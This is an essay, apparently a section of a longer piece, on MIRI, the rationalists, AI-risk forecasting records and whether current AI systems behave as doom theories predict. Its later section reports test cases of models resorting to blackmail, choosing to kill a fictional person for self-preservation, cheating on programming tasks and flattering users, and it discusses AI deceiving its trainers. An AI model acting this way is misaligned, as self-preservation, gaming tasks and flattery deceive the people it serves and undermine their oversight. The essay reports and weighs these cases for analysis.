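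MIRI's best-known result is probably *Logical Induction* (2016) by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues. Bayes' theorem assumes you already know everything that follows from your beliefs, but nobody knows the digit of pi in position 10¹⁰⁰, for example. Garrabrant's method treats probabilities as prices in an imaginary market. A share in "this digit is 7" pays $1 if the digit is 7, and the method sets prices so that no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the digits of pi have no pattern that such programs can exploit, the price settles near 10 cents, which means a probability of about 10%. The method is far too slow to be practical.

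Outsiders disagreed about the value of this work. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its research. The next year it gave $3.75 million, partly because a machine-learning researcher it respected had written a very positive review of *Logical Induction*.

By then AI companies were making rapid progress with neural networks, which don't prove anything before they act. In 2016 Amodei, Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and three others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described problems researchers could study in such systems. Examples included how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase that nobody told it to avoid, or from covering a mess so that it no longer sees one.

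The following year Christiano, Legg, Amodei and colleagues from OpenAI and DeepMind tested a way to teach a system a goal that nobody can write down. Their simulated robot tried various movements, and a person watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one in each. A second network learned to score the clips so that the scores predicted these choices:

P(person prefers A to B) = e^score(A) / (e^score(A) + e^score(B))

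If two clips have equal scores, the formula predicts a 50% chance of either choice. If one clip's score is one point higher, the chance of choosing it is 73%, and if it is two points higher, 88%. The robot then practised whatever earned high scores. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, it could do a backflip. OpenAI later used a version of this technique to turn a program that continues text into ChatGPT.

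Christiano had written a paper on mathematical logic with Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in 2013, so this kind of research didn't come from a rival camp. But it relies on experiments, which can surprise the people who run them. Owain Evans, for example, directs Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley. In one of its recent projects, on what the researchers call subliminal learning, they trained a model to prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on those numbers, and the copy started to prefer owls too, which nobody would have predicted from a theory of perfect agents.

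MIRI doubts that the results of experiments on today's models will apply to a superintelligence. It pursued its own approach instead and in 2018 began keeping most of its new research secret, but at the end of 2020 it announced that this research had largely failed. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* for governments to shut down all large AI training runs. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over research. Soares was still giving interviews about extinction in March 2026, when the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) introduced him as someone who, unlike everyone else, hadn't moved on.

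### Did the field need the rationalists?

Several of the most respected people who warn about AI reached their views in other ways. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-wrote the standard AI textbook and was already asking in its first edition, in 1995, what would happen if the field succeeded. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, thought that general AI was decades away until he saw what chatbots could do and realised that many copies of a digital mind can share whatever any of them learns. Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that he left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely, and that he put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, became alarmed in the months after ChatGPT came out.

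None of them needed the Sequences to notice the problem, which is some reason to think that others would have noticed it too. But they did have some links to the rationalists. A later edition of Russell's textbook discusses Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI, Russell has been an adviser to MIRI, and Open Philanthropy gave his research centre at Berkeley more than $5 million when it opened in 2016. In 2023 Tallinn's Future of Life Institute organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Russell and Bengio were among the more than 30,000 people who signed it. Hinton and Bengio then signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction, published by a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy also supported.

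Rationalists started working on AI safety early and kept going, and by the time Hinton became worried in 2023, the field already had several hundred researchers, a set of named problems, and donors to fund the work. Companies would probably have developed something like training on human feedback anyway, because customers want chatbots that follow instructions. They would have been much less likely to pay people to study whether an AI might deceive its developers years before any AI could.

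The rationalists may also have made the danger worse. If Altman is right, the people who warned about superintelligence helped start two of the companies now trying to build it, and some of them then funded a third. Tallinn and others hoped that careful developers would behave better than careless ones. They may turn out to be right, but the three companies have also pushed each other to go faster.

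### Did effective altruists fire Sam Altman?

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Many people in Silicon Valley blamed effective altruism for the dismissal.

They had some grounds for this. Of the four directors who voted to remove Altman, Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley was on the board of a British charity that ran effective altruist projects. Toner had recently co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's caution, and Altman had tried to remove her from the board over it. When executives warned that the company might collapse, she reportedly answered that its collapse could be consistent with its mission. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and another of the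 four, testified in 2025 that the board had discussed a merger with Anthropic the weekend after the vote and that Toner had supported it most. She disputes his account.

However, the case against Altman came mostly from people outside the movement. Sutskever had sent the other directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, and much of his material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Toner later said the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman hadn't told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. Emmett Shear, who ran the company for three days, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that reviewed the affair for the new board also concluded that the reason was a loss of trust, not safety or the pace of development.

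Toner and McCauley's background may have made them more willing than ordinary directors to put the nonprofit's mission above the investors' money. But under OpenAI's unusual structure, directors were supposed to do that, and the evidence that they fired Altman to slow down AI is weak.

### Sanders and Coxon

In 2026 the argument reached the US Senate. In a video that Senator Bernie Sanders's office released in March, Yudkowsky warned the senator that AI would kill humanity. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic in 2022 and started the nonprofit Palisade Research, also appeared in a viral video with Sanders, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. Ladish had decided that there was now plenty of research on how AI could escape human control but too few people to explain it. Sanders also listened to scientists from outside these circles, bringing together American and Chinese AI researchers in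 April for a 75-minute discussion (Broadband Breakfast, *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*, 2026).

On 3 September, Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. MIRI had been demanding one for years.

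Five days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024 with a similar complaint, his post got 6.1 million views.

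Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, publicly backed Coxon. He put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling a superintelligence. A colleague called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

Lichtenberg points out that the size of the audience doesn't make the warning more credible than earlier ones. Americans had turned against data centres that year, so many were ready to hear bad news about AI, and people also tend to believe a claim more when they keep seeing it. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon says he never saw Anthropic compromise on safety, but fears that the pressure to race will make it cut corners. He had worked there for only four months and left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still owned shares in OpenAI.

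The Wall Street Journal then published a profile of Coxon, and Josh Marshall, the editor of Talking Points Memo, drew on it for his article there, *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*. According to Marshall, Coxon spent his formative years in London's rationalist subculture before moving to the United States. Marshall thinks the popular versions of rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism are full of absurd ideas, and it gives him pause that so many people who fear AI believe them. But he adds that this doesn't show AI is safe.

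Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who was once the Singularity Institute's director of research and is now hostile to its ideas, goes much further. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he describes the resignation as part of an organised campaign. He reports that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college of political technology that has reportedly taken money from effective altruist funds. Coxon reportedly received a scholarship of about $20,000 from Good Ventures in 2022, though Goertzel admits the exact sum is gossip. He also notes that 80,000 Hours has long advised people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within, and that Coxon now hopes to do work like that of the group behind *AI 2027*.

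If these details are right, Coxon probably feared AI before he trained a large model. They don't show that anyone planned his resignation with him, and 80,000 Hours gives its career advice in public. Duncan (2026) argues in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* that the community's history matters because its alumni are now asking the public to trust them about AI.

That history matters most for judging how much Hubinger's agreement with Coxon adds as evidence. Hubinger worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, and he and Coxon learned what to look for from the same community, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if one of them had never heard of Yudkowsky. Some of what Coxon says doesn't depend on his background. For example, he told Axios that the models know when they are being tested and think about it, a claim that researchers who have never read the Sequences can check.

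## How have forecasts made this way turned out?

You can look at the earlier forecasts of people who warn about AI to decide how far to trust them. Yudkowsky has published forecasts about technology since the late 1990s, and some of the first were badly wrong.

Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) collected several of these forecasts. Garfinkel puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a few per cent, which he calls extremely high. But Yudkowsky had begun to write that misaligned AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel thought many people were more frightened than they needed to be because they deferred to Yudkowsky. He wanted them to give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who had thought about AI risk for a long time.

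### Nanotechnology by 2010

In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology, which would let people build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought somebody would almost certainly misuse it and might destroy the planet, so he hoped superintelligence would come first. According to Garfinkel, this fear was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI. Sixteen years after the deadline, nobody has built such technology.

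In 2001 the institute expected its AI to become superhuman between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". It was also designing a programming language, Flare, which it said would solve problems no other language realistically could. Flare never caught on, and Garfinkel knows of no promising later work that builds on the institute's early design for a superhuman AI.

Yudkowsky also had doubts about neural networks, the technology behind today's leading AIs. In a 2008 essay he made fun of people who kept presenting them as a new alternative to older kinds of AI, when they had been around for decades. Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky's picture of AI in those years drew heavily on ordinary programming and gave training little role. But Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody could see how a neural network reached its decisions has held up much better.

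Garfinkel calls his examples cherry-picked and says a complete review would surely give a better impression of Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's defenders had other objections. His website tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person who happens to share his name. The 2001 forecast also came with a warning that it was "only a guess" and depended heavily on funding. In a later essay Yudkowsky brought up one of his 1999 forecasts himself, and pleaded that almost nobody put probability distributions on such things then. (Hanson had been writing about betting on scientific questions since 1990, so the idea was at least available.)

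A forecast still counts toward a person's record after they disown it, though it is reassuring if they have learned from it. Garfinkel's best reason for counting the nanotechnology forecast is that it closely resembles the later one about AI. Both times, Yudkowsky had thought hard about an emerging technology and was far more confident than most people that it would soon bring disaster. One old forecast is weak evidence about the judgment of a man in his forties, but few of his other forecasts are so similar to his current one.

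### Hanson against Yudkowsky

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky spent weeks arguing on their shared blog about how AI would take off. They debated again in person in 2011, and the whole argument fills a 741-page book. They disagreed as much about how to forecast as about AI.

Hanson took an outside view, based on earlier jumps in economic growth. By his rough figures, the human economy doubled every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 1,000 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial age. Growth became about 250 times faster in the first transition and 67 times faster in the second. Another jump of similar size would make the economy double every 3 to 12 weeks. Even at that speed, Hanson expected many companies to take part in the growth and trade with each other, with no single project leaving everyone else behind.

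Yudkowsky thought the invention of farming was a poor guide to a machine that could redesign its own mind, so he reasoned from a causal model. A person's genome fits into less than a gigabyte, and the brain didn't seem very complicated to him compared with a computer's operating system. Chimpanzees have almost the same brain architecture as humans, yet humans are better at every branch of science. He concluded that a few deep insights could be enough to build such a machine, and imagined a small team creating "a brain in a box in a basement" that would then rewrite its own code.

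Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether he really expected twenty orders of magnitude of improvement in a week. Yudkowsky said that this sounded wrong except at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. He thought it might take some years to reach the critical point. Garfinkel finds even this more moderate forecast extreme and thinks the reasons for it were weak. For example, a program that fits in a gigabyte might still need enormous computing power to learn anything.

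Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about which kind of machine would come first. Hanson thought it would probably be a brain emulation, a detailed scan of someone's brain running as software. Yudkowsky expected people to design an AI from scratch before that, and he was right. By 2024, hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots that had learned from text. That year, researchers published a map of all the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. Hanson had also praised Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Garfinkel calls it a clear dead end.

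Hanson predicted what AI would need more accurately than Yudkowsky did. He thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and "content", or accumulated knowledge. Companies now use tens of thousands of chips to train AIs on a large share of the text on the internet, and nobody has built a competitive model with the resources of a small project.

Better algorithms have still mattered a great deal. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that they account for most of the recent growth in what models can do, though he also thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research (Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026)). Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, often far fewer, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on X. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*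 (2026), reported that this surprised people who had assumed much larger numbers. But a single chip doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need

10²⁶ / 10¹⁵ = 10¹¹ seconds,

or about 3,200 years. Yudkowsky was right that ideas can replace a lot of hardware, but he greatly underestimated how much hardware would be left.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The most important disagreement was about takeoff. Yudkowsky's central idea was that AI would become good at improving AI, and until recently almost no evidence existed to test it.

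In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated Anthropic from the inside. It found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast in the year to October as in the year before, and that AI doing AI research was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she explains why doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output:

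1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. Suppose algorithms normally supply 60% of it and computing power 40%. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve (2 − 0.4)/0.6, or about 2.7, times as fast to double the total.
2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If their work and their experiments matter equally, making algorithms improve 2.7 times as fast with the same experiments takes 2.7², or about seven, times as much work.
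3. The easy ideas run out sooner, so the boost has to keep growing. Cotra guesses that it is now around tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about twelve times as productive, which fits surprisingly well. But the public version of METR's report leaves out most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, so outsiders can't check the explanation.

OpenAI published evidence of its own in November. A language model first learns by predicting text, and its "pretraining loss" is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. Yudkowsky recommends the same logarithmic score for human forecasters, but here the sign is reversed, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the company's own code. The loss fell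 by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gives to the correct next piece of text used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

Both sets of figures have less dramatic explanations. OpenAI's president described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The LessWrong user gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up, with plenty of unused computing power available. For Anthropic, nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's pace also doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and that Anthropic's speedup may be the same improvement arriving a year later. If these explanations are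 right, each company sped up once, and its progress was not self-reinforcing.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability, because it leaves out everything a model learns in the second stage of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 could do far more because OpenAI had improved the second stage.

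Even if METR is right, AI that speeds up research today may not set off an intelligence explosion. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) takes the doubling as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. It rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would hold back AI researchers from the start, but leaves open whether a shortage will do so later.

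There is now some evidence for the feedback loop that Yudkowsky described. It comes from big companies with huge data centres that had already sold products to the public for years, and at least two of them have kept pace with each other. In these respects the world looks more like the one Hanson described. Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about what happens once AIs do nearly all the research themselves, and we can't yet tell who was right about that.

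### The mathematics bet

Paul Christiano challenged Yudkowsky to make predictions that would show whose view of AI was better. In November 2021 they found one, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Contestants have two days to solve six very hard problems. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would be capable of winning a gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano looked up old problems and medal thresholds and settled on 8%. He also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth, in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025.

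In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google both scored 35 points out of 42 at the International Math Olympiad, enough for gold. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Willison, 2025) reports that both solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* reports that OpenAI gave its model the same two sessions of four and a half hours that the students had, with no tools or internet access. So Yudkowsky won on the medal, and Christiano was right to doubt that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

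*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) set out in advance how much evidence each result would provide. Yudkowsky had given a gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so a gold medal would double the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view, which is one bit of evidence. Without a gold medal, the odds would move towards Christiano's view by a factor of about 1.1 (0.92/0.84), which is only about an eighth of a bit. Christiano also wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to about 50%, or somewhat less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems.

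One bit is weak evidence, and both men had expected the AI to fail. Christiano called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. The result was also no longer surprising by the time it came. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* notes that models already on the market could sometimes solve a problem of medium difficulty.

More bets would have helped, but they were hard to find. Yudkowsky thought it less likely than Christiano did that the world economy would double within four years before the world ended. Christiano was willing to bet on this, but Yudkowsky could hardly win until the end of the world was close, when he would have little time to use the money.

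### How did the professional forecasters do?

Superforecasters tend to start from the outside view, and their good records are on questions about the next few months or years. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, they debated threats to humanity with specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The median AI specialist gave roughly a 3% chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster about 0.4%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side had changed the other's views much after four months, even though the organisers paid for persuasive arguments.

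By 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both the specialists and the superforecasters had underestimated AI. On three tests of language models, the specialists had assigned probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that AI actually reached. The superforecasters had assigned them 9%, 7% and 20%.

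The tournament also asked about the Olympiad. The wording was not quite the same as in Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet, but the forecasts are close enough to compare. The last column gives each forecaster's surprise in bits, where a smaller number is better:

| Forecaster | Probability of a gold medal by 2025 | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 5.4 |
| Christiano | 8% | 3.6 |
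| Specialists in the tournament | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2.6 |

Yudkowsky gave the medal seven times the probability that the superforecasters did. This is a real success, though it's only one question.

Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the specialists. Both groups were too optimistic about clean technology, the specialists more so. The specialists expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 320,000. The real figure was 10,000. A simple formula that continued the current trend, which is a mechanical kind of outside view, was more accurate than the individual judgements of either group's members.

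Extending a trend is hard because you have to choose which trend to continue. Benjamin Todd found this when he scored the last 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether AI would keep up the faster pace it had set since 2024 or fall back to the older one, so he often guessed halfway between them. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasts were lower, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

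Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI wouldn't solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

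Some forecasters did better. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, Epoch AI describes a survey whose median forecast for AI's FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right. The same respondents underestimated AI's score on a hacking test by 20 percentage points. Todd was also right that AI would have little effect on total employment and economic output by now, but his forecast of AI companies' revenue may turn out to be too high.

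*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that many readers had found far-fetched, was among the best forecasts he scored. Its two lead forecasters checked their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) and found that AI was improving at about 65% of the pace they had described. They later raised this estimate to about 75%, and Todd puts it at 70% to 90%. The scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by then. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff it describes for 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

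*AI 2027*, published in 2025, extrapolated from years of measurements. Yudkowsky had no comparable data in 2001. Detailed causal models seem to forecast much better when there are data to correct them.

### What should a mixed record change?

Richard Ngo strongly disagreed with Garfinkel's conclusion in the comments on his post, arguing that most people with cleaner records than Yudkowsky have them because they never made big claims. For someone who explores a new subject, he wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but said that after correcting for this he would still give the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more weight than almost anyone else's.

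Garfinkel answered that someone can be an unusually original thinker without giving unusually reliable probability estimates. By 2022 almost everyone in the community already took AI risk seriously, but they needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was nearer to 5% or 99%.

Ngo doubted that many decisions depend on the exact probability that AI will kill everyone. Rohin Shah offered a counterexample, the decision whether to fund work to stop a pandemic from wiping out humanity. If the probability is 50%, the work matters in half of all possible futures. If it is 99.99%, which Shah had heard second-hand was Yudkowsky's figure, the work matters in one future out of 10,000, so it is worth 5,000 times less.

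Ngo replied that you shouldn't plug another person's probability into your own calculation like this. He would give each serious worldview a share of the money and spend that share on whatever is most important according to that worldview. Doubling your trust in Yudkowsky from 10% to 20% would then move only a tenth of your budget. Shah agreed that this was a reasonable way to defer, but thought a tenth of the budget was still a lot.

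Ngo's argument is stronger on the question of which ideas to take seriously. Yudkowsky said that AI would be among the most important events in history at a time when most experts ignored the possibility, and anyone who listened to him in 2008 had a long head start. Ngo also gives Yudkowsky credit because effective altruists moved so far towards his views in the following decade. This is weaker evidence, since Yudkowsky's own writing persuaded many of them.

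Garfinkel has the stronger argument about numerical forecasts. Yudkowsky's early dates were wrong, and he has since called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", which leaves few dated forecasts of his to check. But in 2011 Shane Legg of DeepMind gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, mainly because he expected computing power to keep growing, and that forecast looks very good today. On mechanisms, Yudkowsky himself wrote of OpenAI's loss figures that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

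Nobody can score forecasts that superintelligence will kill us yet. Someone who puts the chance at 99% and someone who puts it at 5% both expect us to be alive until somebody builds one, so our survival so far favours neither of them. Accuracy on other questions doesn't show who is right either. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament's participants, those who had been more accurate about the near future were no more or less worried about extinction than the rest.

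## Do today's AI systems behave as the theory says?

Nobody can test whether a superintelligence would kill us without building one, but people already use weaker AI systems every day. If training tends to give AIs the wrong goals, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, these systems might already show signs of it. In November 2025, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued that current systems don't show such signs, and that Yudkowsky and Soares would keep their theory however the systems behaved.

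The three men founded Mechanize, the company that works on automating jobs, and published their essay on its website. A ban on advanced AI would probably ruin their business, so their claims need careful checking. But Barnett, who also checked Yudkowsky's figures on Japan, was making much the same criticism of MIRI before Mechanize existed.

### Alien or human?

In an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour. In tests, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, and several models chose to kill a fictional person to preserve themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". An update made ChatGPT flatter its users, and some chatbots drew their users into delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares think you would expect all this from AIs with "alien drives" that only mostly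 lead to helpful behaviour.

Mechanize answers that these are human failings. People blackmail, cheat and flatter each other, and some, like Hitler, have been extreme antisemites. It adds that the behaviour is rare, and that most chatbots, like most people, are not extremely antisemitic.

S.K., a LessWrong user who replied to the essay paragraph by paragraph, gives some stranger examples. One version of ChatGPT developed a persona obsessed with spirals and urged users to post about it on Reddit. Claude models talking to each other have drifted into what people call "spiritual bliss". Grok's instructions had reportedly told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them, and it responded by calling itself MechaHitler, which hardly any human would do.

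Some of this behaviour looks human and some doesn't, and the word "alien" is too vague to show which theory the behaviour supports. Whether AIs are alien may not matter much. One reader of Mechanize's essay on the EA Forum called the issue a red herring, because a human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous if he wanted different things from everyone else. That's true, but a powerful human would probably want some other people around. AIs that pick up human motives from our writing could still be tyrants, but they would be less likely to have no use for us at all.

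### What does "unfalsifiable" mean?

Mechanize's more serious charge is that nothing could count against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares cite an AI's misbehavior as evidence for it, but when an AI is friendly, they answer that its developers trained it to sound friendly, so its friendliness shows little about what it wants.

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. "This volcano will erupt by 2030" is falsifiable because it would be contradicted if 2030 arrived without an eruption, whereas no quiet period, however long, would contradict "This volcano will erupt some day."

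The book's main claim is falsifiable in principle, since it would be false if somebody built a superintelligence with today's methods and we all survived. But nobody should want to run that test, and the opposite claim is no easier to check, because only our extinction would refute it. MIRI's defenders therefore say it's unfair to call only one of the two claims unfalsifiable.

Bayes' theorem offers a more useful test, because a theory can gain or lose support without anything refuting it outright. Suppose you think the theory has a 50% chance of being true. If it's true, there is a 90% chance that some model will try blackmail in a test this year, and if it's false, there is a 60% chance. Then:

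- If a model tries blackmail, your probability should rise to 0.45/0.75, or 60%.
- If none does, it should fall to 0.05/0.25, or 20%.

The average of these two figures, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal the 50% you started with (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%). So if blackmail makes you more confident in a theory, a year without blackmail must make you less confident. Yudkowsky and Soares cite their six cases as evidence, so it should count against their theory if similar cases stop turning up. That makes the theory easier to test than Mechanize claims, but it also means they can't dismiss good behaviour as irrelevant when the theory made it less likely.

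### Predicting the end without the middle

When people ask Yudkowsky for predictions about the next few years, he answers that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. You can't predict the moves of Stockfish, a chess program far better than any human, but you can be sure it will beat you.

The principle is correct, but we trust Stockfish to win because it has already won a huge number of games. Chess players also agree on the rules and on what winning means. To apply the example to AI, you first have to show that AI will be our opponent. A theory about an endpoint also usually implies something about the path to it. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth may not know its colour, but she can tell you where to point a telescope next month.

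Another reader of Mechanize's essay objected to the demand for experiments. He argued that if you can think of a way for an AI to deceive the people training it, a more capable AI could think of it too, even if today's models can't. In his view, replying that there is "no empirical evidence" misses the point of a logical argument. He's right that such an argument can show a danger worth preparing for. But Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is close to certain, and to support that claim they need to know how often training produces an AI that deceives, as well as that it could.

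### The colleague with the cookies

Chatbots are nearly always polite. Mechanize compares doubting their motives to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is planning to poison everybody, which is possible but implausible without specific evidence.

We trust the colleague partly because people have eaten an enormous number of office cookies without harm, and partly because we know nobody picked her from thousands of candidates for looking generous. Developers select a chatbot in a similar way when they train it repeatedly until it sounds friendly. Suppose an AI that cares about people is polite in 99% of conversations, and one that has only learned to sound caring is polite in 98%. A polite conversation then multiplies the odds that the AI cares by 99/98, or about 1.01. A thousand similar conversations add little evidence, because they aren't independent tests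 of what the AI would do in a different situation.

Barnett's better argument is that people constantly put AIs into situations that weren't in their training. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he grants that GPT-4 might be faking its good conduct, but finds it more plausible that it carries over to new situations, as good conduct often does in people. He doesn't think this settles what smarter systems would do.

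S.K. replies, as Yudkowsky would, that we learn little from the good behaviour of models that have no chance of taking over. But a dishonest cashier who can't open the safe might still take money from an open till, so we can learn something from how models behave when they have smaller opportunities to misbehave.

The two sides haven't agreed on a list of predictions, but their arguments imply roughly these:

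| What we can observe | If Yudkowsky and Soares are right | If Mechanize is right |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday conversations | Friendly | Friendly |
| Situations unlike the training | Good behaviour often breaks down | Good behaviour mostly continues |
| Fixes for bad behaviour | Often hide it or work only in similar cases | Usually work in new cases too |
| Stronger models with more freedom | New and more serious misbehaviour | Problems that developers notice and correct |

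Everyday conversations can't help us choose between them, but the other three rows can.

### Did MIRI expect AIs to misunderstand us?

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined using a wish-granting machine to save your mother from a burning building. You ask it to move her far from the building's centre, and it does so by blowing the building up. You could add conditions, but you would need a great many to capture everything you care about.

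A language model today would immediately identify what is wrong with that plan. Barnett thinks this should make MIRI more optimistic. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he argues that MIRI saw a major problem in specifying human values in a form that a machine could use and people could inspect. He stresses that he isn't accusing MIRI of thinking that AIs would fail to understand those values. GPT-4 can distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, and will give you its answer, so he thinks much of the specification problem has gone away.

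MIRI's researchers replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand us, and that the hard part was making it care. They denied that the hard part was ever answering everyday moral questions. Some of the dispute comes from the phrase "human values", which can mean what people say when you ask them, or what they would want if they knew far more and had thought for far longer. GPT-4 is good at describing the first, but nobody knows how to check its answers about the second.

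The orthogonality thesis supports MIRI here, but Barnett is right that something unexpected and useful happened. If a model already has a good concept of what people want, training may only have to connect its behaviour to that concept. This is moderate evidence against the premise that training won't give an AI the goals we intend. The evidence would be stronger if MIRI had clearly predicted the opposite. The argument has gone on so long partly because MIRI didn't specify precisely in its early writing what a system like GPT-4 would be able to do.

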